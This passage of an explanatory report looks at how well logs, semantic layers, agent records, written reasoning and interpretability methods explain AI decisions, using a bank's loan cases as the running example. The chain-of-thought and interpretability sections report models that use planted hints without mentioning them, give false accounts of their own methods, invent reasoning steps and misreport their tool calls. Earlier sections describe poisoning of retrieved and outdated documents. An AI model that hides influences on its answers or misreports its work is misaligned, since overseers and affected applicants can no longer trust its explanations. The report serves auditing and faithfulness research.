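This suggests that whether the model cites a document may depend partly on name matching, which runs alongside the process that produces the answer. That could help explain why planting Heath Ledger's name in a cartoon summary led to a citation, although Khan and Bhuyan used a different model. However, van Dort and Heuss did not map how Llama produces its answers, so they could not test how much the two processes overlap. Their main experiments also used only one document at a time. Testing documents that name Uganda but not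 its capital would help separate matching a name from finding the answer.

### What a retrieval log still establishes

A log of retrieved documents can show exactly what text the model received, but not which parts the model used. If the letter cites a passage that is not in the log, the citation is false. If a policy document is missing from the log, the model did not read it while writing that letter, although it could have seen a copy in training.

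The log also includes the passages the model did not cite. Faizan and Alharthi point out that an attacker could influence an answer by changing which documents the system retrieves, without forging any of them. An investigator who had only the list of citations could miss a document retrieved this way. Faizan and Alharthi recommend recording the retrieved documents, the cited ones, the estimated influence of each, and how the system calculated it.

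Some faults are visible without testing what influenced the model. Suppose the bank raised its limit from 40 to 45 per cent in March, and the log shows that the search program fetched February's policy for a letter in April. The bank knows it has to correct the letter and fix the search, whether the model took the figure from passage 2 or remembered it.

If the log also contains the full text of the passages, their order, the instructions, the model version and its settings, the bank can repeat the run and change one thing. It could replace 40 with 43 in every passage that states the limit. If the model then writes 43, the test shows that it can take the figure from the passages. If it still writes 40 and cites passage 2, the applicant has good reason to doubt that the original figure came from the cited passage.

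## Does semantic context make answers explainable or only more accurate?

Semantic context, the recorded meaning of data, often makes a language model's answers about a database more accurate and easier to check, but it rarely explains why the model used one definition or query over another.

Suppose an executive at the bank asks an AI system, "How many active customers do we have?" A language model reads the names of the bank's tables and columns and writes a query, which the database then runs. No column has the name "active customer", so the model has to guess what the phrase means:

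| Possible meaning of "active customer" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has an open account | 100,000 |
| Has an account with any transaction in the past 90 days, including interest paid by the bank | 92,000 |
| Made a payment, transfer or withdrawal in the past 90 days | 64,000 |

All three queries run without errors. The executive could not tell from the number 92,000 that it includes people who have forgotten they have an account. If the bank has recorded the last meaning as its official definition, the model can look it up.

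### Where the definition might be recorded

A semantic layer links business terms to tables and calculations. For example, its entry for "active customer" would specify the transactions table, the 90-day period and the kinds of transaction that count. Talisman (2026), in *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers*, traces these layers to companies whose teams each calculated "revenue" differently.

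An ontology defines kinds of things and the relations between them. Talisman's example is SNOMED CT, a medical ontology in which "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" refer to the same condition. The bank's ontology might specify that both people and companies can be customers, and that a joint account has two holders. A knowledge graph stores particular facts in these terms, such as which customer holds which account.

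"Context layer" is a looser term. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) uses it for documentation that an AI agent looks up while working on a query. *Semantic density* (Raman Jones, 2026) reports that giving agents enough context is expensive but has become a priority for the firms that build them.

How the system uses the definition matters more than what the record is called. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes a "context form", a document that the model reads and may misapply, from a "runtime form", in which software turns a chosen definition into a query.

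### How much definitions improve accuracy

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), an early benchmark from the data company data.world, tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about insurance data. The model answered 16.7 per cent correctly when it wrote queries from the table definitions alone, and 54.2 per cent when it had an ontology and queried a knowledge graph of the same data. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right from the table definitions and more than a third right with the graph. The two versions also used different query languages, so the semantic context may not account for the whole gain.

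*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reran 11 of these questions 20 times each for dbt Labs, which makes a semantic layer. On the original tables, newer models that wrote their own queries were right 64.5 per cent of the time, up from 32.7 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023. After the researchers added three better-organised tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90.0 per cent and GPT-5.3 Codex 84.1 per cent. When the models also used the semantic layer, they reached 98.2 and 100 per cent respectively.

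Well-named tables can partly replace a semantic layer. *The 7-Table Fallacy* describes a test in which Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck got 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on another benchmark from the table definitions alone. The article presents the result as sound but unlikely to carry over to large companies, whose data is much messier.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another semantic-layer company. They gave three models 99 questions about a retailer's data, with and without a short document of definitions and conventions. With the document, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 67.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5 to 68.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.5 to 68.7 for GPT-5.4, but all three models still got almost a third of the questions wrong. The differences between models were not statistically significant in either condition. An analyst who knew the dataset wrote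 the document, so a document written with less knowledge might help less.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of the definitions from that of the tools and instructions that often come with them. Ye's experiment does. It used questions about a payments company's data, mostly about card fees. In one condition, the model could look up definitions and rules. In another, it had the same tools and instructions, but every entry was empty. In a third, it had no lookup tools, but its instructions included the company's whole manual, which was the source of the definitions. The table shows accuracy on the hard questions.

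| Model | Tables only | Empty entries | Whole manual | Definitions to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

Filling in the empty entries raised accuracy by 26 to 36 percentage points, so the content mattered more than the tools. The comparison with the manual is harder to interpret, because the entries also resolved some choices that the manual left open. Reversing one of these choices would have changed the answers to 87 of 97 questions that Ye checked. On the few hard questions that were not about fees, the definitions gave no detectable advantage over the manual.

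### Checking the query

For one of Ye's questions, the model had to find the average fee that a card scheme called NexPay would charge on a 50-euro credit transaction. In the fee table, a blank in the "credit" column means that the fee rule applies to both credit and other transactions. When the model could look up the definitions, it included the rows with blanks and got the correct answer, 0.352294. With the manual or the tables alone, it left those rows out and got 0.353053.

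Nobody would spot the mistake from a number so close to the right one. But someone who knows the rule about blanks can see it in the query, which contains the condition `is_credit = true` instead of `is_credit IS NULL OR is_credit = true`. This is a real gain in explainability. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it carefully, crediting semantic layers with improving "the interpretability of generated queries".

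The executive would benefit in the same way. The system could show the bank's definition beside the figure of 64,000, along with a query that counts each customer with a qualifying transaction. The query and the rows it used are a complete explanation of the number, as with the missed-payment rule.

A checker would still have to read the whole query, because a query can contain every required rule and still combine them wrongly. Ye looked for six fee rules in the queries for 97 questions that needed all six. GPT-5.6 included them all 98 per cent of the time when it could look up the definitions and 4 per cent of the time with the manual. But within each condition, correct and incorrect attempts were about equally likely to include all six.

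### Explaining the model's choice

The query shows that the model left out the blank rows, but not why. The manual contained the rule, so the model had it in both conditions. Ye suggests that the model could use the rule more easily when a single lookup returned it than when it was in the middle of a long prompt. For Sonnet 5, Ye concedes that the amount of text might have hurt performance instead, and that the queries cannot distinguish between these explanations because the rule would be missing under either one.

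A log of lookups doesn't show whether the definitions caused an answer either. With the definitions, GLM missed 33 questions that it had answered correctly with the manual or the tables alone. It had looked up the documentation for 26 of them. When Ye ran GLM again with the same definitions and only a small software fix, overall accuracy was similar, but 94 of 401 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, which the definitions alone cannot explain.

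The runtime form leaves the model with fewer choices. In dbt's system, the model picks a metric, such as "active customers", and the categories to group it by, and software writes the query. Ganz and Perigaud say the query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks correctly. They also say that a question outside the semantic layer produces an error message instead of a plausible wrong number.

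That guarantee depends on which metric the model chooses. Suppose the bank's marketing team has a separate metric, "engaged customers", that includes anyone who opened the bank's app. If the model picks that metric, the software will calculate it correctly, but the result won't answer the executive's question. The executive could notice the wrong metric on the screen but would not learn why the model chose it. *GROUND* (2026) describes a system that enforces definitions on the query itself, but reports that recognising an undefined metric and deciding to ask for clarification are still probabilistic and depend on the model's ability.

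### When two definitions conflict

The bank may have an old policy that counts anyone active in the past year and a new one that counts only the past 90 days. Each has a recorded date and owner. Experiments suggest that models use such information unreliably, so the model may not prefer the current policy.

Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins, and the question asks which team he played for on 16 July 2025. Each version had the date of its last edit and the date on which someone had supposedly collected a copy. The collection date should not matter, because copying an old page does not update it.

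The researchers labelled one version as collected on the day in the question and the other as collected a day later, then swapped the labels. Five open models were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the matching date than when the newer one did. Telling these models to ignore collection dates made little difference. The accuracy of two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, changed by no more than 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages.

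Stating when a source stopped applying works better than only giving its date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) showed models 50 pieces of once-valid guidance and asked questions set either before or after the guidance lapsed. Dates alone changed the models' answers only slightly. When the text also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The bank should therefore mark its old policy "replaced on 1 March", because the year it was written may not be enough.

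Models also respond to the kind of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting statements about invented people and things. Most models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals or social media users. But repeating one social media user's statement made all of them favour it over a government source's. *The SMeL Test* (2025) also found that models were poor at judging information by its source.

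Asking the model about its preferences may not help. Schuster and colleagues asked which source was more credible, and the model's answer contradicted its behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons. Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified evidence as out of date but followed it anyway. If the bank's model uses the new policy, the records show that the policy was current and that the finance department owned it, but the model may have chosen it because its text appeared twice.

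### Paths through a knowledge graph

Some systems answer a question by following links in a knowledge graph and show the path they took. *The Path Matters* (2026) tests a system in which a language model chooses one link at a time from a numbered list and software follows it. The answer is the place where the path ends, so the path produces the answer, much as a query does. The model's reason for choosing each link remains unknown.

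Other systems give paths to a language model, which then writes the answer itself. *KnowPath* (2025) claims that displaying part of the graph can "significantly enhance the interpretability of the results". But it also describes a rival system that displayed a chain of reasoning for a football question, then relied on the model's own reasoning and wrongly answered "Blackburn Rovers".

Several paths can also lead to the same answer. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) gives the example of the rapper and actor Tupac Shakur and the film *Gridlock'd*. One path goes from Shakur through a role to the film, and others go through a song on which he featured. All end at the right film, but only the path through the role shows that he acted in it. A system that displays this path may still have found the film through the song.

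*KG-TRACES* (2025) describes a model that tags each claim in its reasoning as coming from the graph or from its own inference. Another model judged that the supplied paths supported 81.0 per cent of the claims tagged as coming from the graph. *KG-TRACES* concludes that the tags largely reflect where the claims came from, but the test shows only that the paths support most of these claims. As with citations, a path can support a claim that the model already remembered.

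Changing the graph is a better test of whether an answer depends on it. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) reports that models performed about as well after researchers altered their graphs until the facts meant something very different. The models therefore cannot have been relying on the facts the way a human reader would. Newer models may behave differently. A developer could test one by replacing a link in the displayed path and checking whether the answer changes.

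### The case for fixing the data first

Defenders of semantic context could accept all of this and reply that the executive needs the right number and a way to check it, and doesn't need to know why the model chose a definition. On this view, most failures in organisations come from wrong, outdated or misunderstood data, and studying the model's internals wouldn't fix them.

There is good evidence that such failures are common and hard to notice. In Rumiantsau and Fokeev's tests, models without the document often added up daily stock counts as if each day's stock were new, which gave totals about 1,000 times too large. The models also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today, although the data ended in 2009. Switching between the three models did not solve these problems, but writing down the conventions solved many of them. Outdated documents can also mislead a model that would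 otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single one overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had previously got right.

It is less clear how many failures in real organisations start this way, because this evidence comes from benchmarks, several run by companies that sell semantic layers. Recorded definitions can also be wrong. If someone enters 900 days instead of 90, every report will show the same inflated number of active customers. The mistake is at least written down where an employee can find and correct it.

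The defenders' argument works better for a count of customers than for the bank's credit model. If the model uses "active customer" as an input, the definition and the query can explain why a refused applicant's file has "no" in that column, but not whether the "no" affected the refusal.

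## Do agent logs and written reasoning record why a model acted?

An agent's log can show what a language model received and did, but the only explanation it usually contains for the model's choices is one the model wrote, which may leave out something that influenced those choices. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in steps, each time choosing a tool, such as a database search, and reading the result before choosing again.

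Suppose the bank uses an agent for the loan applications that its credit model leaves undecided. The agent looks up the credit history, searches the policy manuals, reads the notes in the customer's file and recommends approval or refusal. One file contains a note from a branch manager who wants the bank to turn the applicant down. The agent reads the note, recommends refusal and cites the applicant's short credit history as the reason. The bank wants to know whether the note affected the recommendation.

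### What an agent's log contains

A full log of this case would include the agent's instructions, the application, every tool call with its inputs and result, everything the model wrote, and the model's version and settings. Many systems also save the agent's state after each step so it can resume after a crash.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) fits this material into W3C's PROV standard. It adds AI agents to PROV's existing category for agents, and treats each tool use and each model call as an activity. A model call *used* a prompt and a particular model, and the response *was generated by* that call. If a tool relied on the response, another link connects the tool use to the model call.

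Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model uses sensor readings to predict how different control settings would affect later layers. Another program scores the options, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose one. That choice feeds into the next layer's input, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The laboratory is still developing this system, and Souza and colleagues demonstrated their records on a workflow that imitates it. The records let an engineer trace a bad choice back to the sensor readings and forward to every layer it affected. This would show whether the problem began with a faulty sensor or with GPT-4o's response to good data.

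One of their sample queries asks for the reasoning behind the choice for layer 2. The system answers by retrieving the scores, the physics model's output and GPT-4o's response. The "reasoning" is therefore whatever GPT-4o wrote, and the record contains no test of whether it is true.

### Separate fields for the agent's reasons

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a more structured log called the Agent Execution Record. At every step, the agent fills in three fields: its intent in choosing the action, its observation about what the result means, and its inference about what to do next. The record also includes each version of the agent's plan, its final verdict, and the steps that support that verdict. Its main purpose is to compare thousands of runs, for example to find how often agents change their plans after the first step.

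In their example, an agent receives a report that programs cannot connect to a payments database, which runs on several machines. It looks up the database's network name, gets three addresses and rules out a naming fault. It then finds that the listener, the program that accepts connections, is not running on the third machine. The agent notes that this explains the failed connections but not why the listener stopped. It changes its plan, examines the third machine and concludes that the machine had run out of memory.

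Vispute and Kadam argue that one could not reliably recover these reasons from an ordinary log afterwards. They imagine two runs in which the agent checks the listener, first because it is working through every layer of the system in order, and then because it has noticed "TNS", a prefix in Oracle's connection error codes, in the error message. The calls, results and saved states are identical in both runs, but the agent's intentions differ. They add that a result such as "no listener" does not show what the agent took it to mean, and that models word their conclusions too variably for software to extract them consistently.

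This is a reasoned argument rather than a proof, and Vispute and Kadam have planned an evaluation but not yet reported one. The argument is also weaker for complete logs than it first appears, because they count the full text of every model response as part of the record. If the same model received and wrote exactly the same text in both runs, it did the same computation before the call, apart from rounding. The runs can differ in intention only if the models differ, like the bank's two credit models that refused one applicant for different reasons, or if the log omits some of the text. A complete log may therefore determine why the agent acted without containing the reason in a form that anyone can read.

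The new fields don't solve this problem, because an agent that reacted to "TNS" could still write that it was checking every layer in order. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the fields contain the agent's own report, which it may have constructed after the fact. They compare the fields to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported but still useful for audits. That comparison supports keeping the fields, but a hospital can also check the notes by questioning the doctor and examining the patient.

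### Comparing the report with the calls

Vispute and Kadam propose checking the agent's account against logs it cannot alter. Separate programs record the agent's tool requests, commands and file changes. After the run, another program compares these logs with the agent's account and calculates a score from 0 to 1. The comparison can find calls that the agent invented, left out or reported with the wrong inputs. In one case, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when it had searched Ashburn.

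| Part of the record | Entry for the listener check | What independent logs can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Check the listener on every machine | The agent made this call |
| Result | No listener on machine 3 | The tool returned this |
| Intent | Find the failing machine | The call suits this aim |
| Observation | The missing listener explains the failures | The result is consistent with this |
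| Inference | Change the plan and investigate machine 3 | The agent then did so |

Either intention in the two imagined runs would pass the comparison, because the agent checked the listener both times. A false conclusion can pass too. In the database example, the agent writes after its first step that all three addresses are "responding", and it later rules out a network fault on the grounds that every machine was reachable. But its only call in that step was a name lookup, which returns addresses without contacting the machines. The comparison would show no error, because the tool and the input match the independent log. An engineer could spot the mistake by reading the raw result.

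A record of what happens before and after a request can reveal more about its purpose than the request itself. In *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026) describe two people whose conversations with an AI assistant look almost the same, although one is fixing errors and the other is copying answers. The code each person runs before and after asking for help shows the difference. Taufer and colleagues studied human users, but an agent's later actions can similarly be evidence for or against its stated aim.

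Independent logs would prove that the agent opened the branch manager's note, even if the agent's report left it out. To find out whether the note affected the outcome, the bank would have to run the case several times with it and several times without it. Vispute and Kadam's record already allows something similar, since users can replay the saved tool results with a different model or a new prompt. Deleting "TNS" from the error message and replaying the case would also help to distinguish their two imagined runs.

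### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

The bank could also read the agent's written reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. Researchers often treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers presented it as a way to make a model interpretable.

To test whether the text is faithful, researchers plant something like the manager's note and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer from a supposed expert could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. Young's own experiment has four steps:

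1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to that option.
4. In those cases, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 models with public weights. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7 per cent of the time. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size did little to predict them. The kind of hint mattered as well:

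| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The manager's note is most like the professor's opinion, which models acknowledged only about half the time.

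A model's final answer often omits a hint that its reasoning mentions. A rough keyword search found a mention in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An applicant who receives only the bank's letter could therefore miss an influence that the agent's log records.

The exact rates are not very reliable. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier one, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the test for acknowledgement was broader. The choice of judge alone can change the rate substantially. For one Qwen model, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgement in 68.3 per cent of cases, while a keyword search backed by three other models found it in 98.9 per cent of the same cases. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How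 You Measure*, concludes that such a rate is not an objective property of a model. Comparisons made with the same judge are more informative.

### Results from newer models

Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* repeated Anthropic's test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes followed wrong hints, and the GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it. Every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of about 34 percentage points. Some of this difference doesn't reflect unreported use of hints, since a model may solve a question by itself on the second attempt. When Redwood Research dropped the questions that models sometimes got right without a hint, the difference fell to 19 points.

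For the newest models, Redwood Research could see only summaries of the reasoning, so some omissions may come from the summaries. A bank that used one of these models through the model's developer would also have only summaries in its log. Full reasoning text may also become harder to read. Forkast reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are less legible than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

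In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the bank's case. They asked 15 open models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of which side the user favoured. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or, in identical wording, in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. When an answer took the user's side, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to suit the user.

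All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they had a summary. Instructing them to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models but widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed largely because the models became worse at recording the influence of the user's message.

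Some answers may have matched the user's view by coincidence, because each question had only two sides. If tool results influence models less, coincidence could explain part of the gap. Even so, an agent gets most of its information about a case through its tools, so tests that put hints in the user's message may make its reasoning look more complete than it is.

### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

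Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network does many things at once, and any readable account must leave some of them out. If the agent did weigh the short credit history, its explanation could be true but incomplete.

They tested three small models whose reasoning failed to mention an influential hint at least 80 per cent of the time. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, some of the answers changed, so the text had been contributing to those answers. With the professor hint, one Llama model's answers changed in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. They also sampled many responses to each question. The chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor hint was close to 90 per cent for a Gemma model but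 below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. Sampling more responses barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was a data tag or a visual mark.

The sampling result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions a hint only 13 per cent of the time would still have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. The bank's log contains only the response that led to the recommendation. If that response left out something that influenced it, sampling 15 more would not correct the omission.

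Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that reasoning can help produce an answer without revealing everything behind it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. This changed the answers, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted thoughts only 35.3 per cent of the time when they were plausible and 5.1 per cent when they were extreme. Models can also build arguments around an answer without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that, when asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes argued for "yes" both times.

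### Tasks that require written reasoning

Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Most hints in these experiments simply state an answer, which a model can adopt without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, tested clues that take some work to use, on mathematics problems that each model had failed ten times. One clue gives the answer as the last two digits of 123 × 456 + 789 − 35 (42). A model that answered correctly after receiving a clue had almost certainly used it.

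METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not work out without written reasoning. In only three runs, the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs that had no clue.

METR used a looser standard of faithfulness than the earlier studies. In an invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This counts as faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the model gives a false origin for the numbers. The experiment was also artificial because METR strongly instructed the models to use the clues.

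Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. With simple hints, the share of answers that followed the hint without mentioning it was 3 to 38 percentage points above the rate without a hint. With hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points above. Dhoot could not tell whether models ignored the harder hints because they were unable to use them or less inclined to. Which tasks need written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models had to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do them without writing anything. A bank that upgraded its agent might therefore find less of the agent's work in its written reasoning.

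A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced a loan recommendation. The model may need visible steps to work out whether an applicant meets a complicated affordability rule, but it may not need them to give weight to a manager's opinion or a postcode. METR similarly warns that a model could take a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a job application without any sign of it in the reasoning.

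A planted hint may influence a model even before its reasoning starts. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's internal activity to predict whether it would rely on such a hint. Predictions based on activity measured before the model wrote any reasoning were as accurate as those of another language model that read the entire text.

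## What does examining a model's internals show that data records cannot?

Researchers who examine a model's internals can sometimes find the intermediate steps that led to an output, then change one to see whether the output changes. Data records do not contain these steps, because the model computes them from its weights as it runs. A mechanistic explanation accounts for an output in terms of the model's internal components and what each computes.

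The bank's credit model is easy to explain this way because one of its two weights is for income and the other is for district. A language model has billions of unlabeled weights, so researchers first have to find parts they can name.

### Features

A language model passes its text through many layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and neurons process the information at each token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that one neuron often seems to do several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to label. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024:

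1. They recorded what went into and came out of Haiku's neurons as it processed text.
2. They trained the transcoder to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, with a penalty for having many units active at once.
3. They looked at the passages in which a unit was most active and gave it a label, such as "Texas".

These units are called features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million of them, and on average 235 were active for each token. The features' labels are people's interpretations and can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

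### Activation patching

Activation patching, the method van Dort and Heuss used to study Llama's citations, replaces internal values with values from another run to see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did a version of this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin":

1. They ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that represented California.
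2. They ran the original prompt again, but suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones.
3. They checked the answer, which was now "Sacramento".

The prompt still said Dallas when the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is evidence that Haiku was using an intermediate step for the state. Changing only the prompt would have been less informative, because a model that had memorised both answers would also have switched. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step was not the only route.

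### Attribution graphs

Patching is most useful when researchers already have a particular step in mind. An attribution graph suggests steps to test, by showing how the features active on one prompt affected each other and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Replace the neurons with features, and add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt.
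2. Keep the attention patterns as they were in the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output, and group similar features together.
5. Test the main steps by changing them in the original model.

The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s* → *t*)

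where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 1.5. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.8 and nothing else contributes, the total is 2.3, and "say Austin" becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. The contributions add up in this simple way only because the first two steps replaced or fixed the parts of the model that don't.

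Removing the minor nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph shows parallel routes. One makes a rough estimate, in which features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, in which features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The routes then combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The full graph also has a route of medium precision.

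Ameisen and colleagues tested these routes by reversing the activity of particular features. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the rough estimate mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the graph does not predict every digit. Suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit route.

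The step that pairs 6 with 9 has a mathematical explanation. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. To detect sums of 5 directly from the two numbers, a single feature would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two sums use the same four inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's totals for the first pair add up to the same amount as its totals for the second. If both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second must be too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

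Lindsey and colleagues' findings make it less likely that Claude repeated the answer to 36 + 59 from its training data, as GeekWire suggested it may have. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when Haiku predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku may have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it uses that fact in sums it is unlikely to have memorised whole.

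Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for that conversation showed the same parallel routes as before. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them by a separate process.

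### Four accounts of the same answer

The methods covered so far would give very different accounts of why Haiku answered 95:

| Account | What it would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | The prompt, the model version, the settings and the time of the run | Everything between the prompt and the answer |
| Training data attribution | Training examples, perhaps other sums, with a score for how much each one made "95" more likely | The method the model learned from them |
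| Haiku's own explanation | Adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens | The rough estimate and the separate route for the last digit |
| Internal trace | The parallel routes and the results of suppressing them | Where the model learned them, and whatever the error nodes hide |

Lineage and attribution could both be entirely accurate here without contradicting Haiku's false account of its method. Only the internal trace does that.

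The same kind of trace can expose false reasoning about less trivial matters. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Claude claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no internal evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps leading to that answer. The bank suspects its agent did something similar, starting from the branch manager's opinion and then finding a reason in the credit history. The tools miss much of what a model does, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence against Claude's claim than finding a different one.

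### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even those cases capture only a small part of what the model did.

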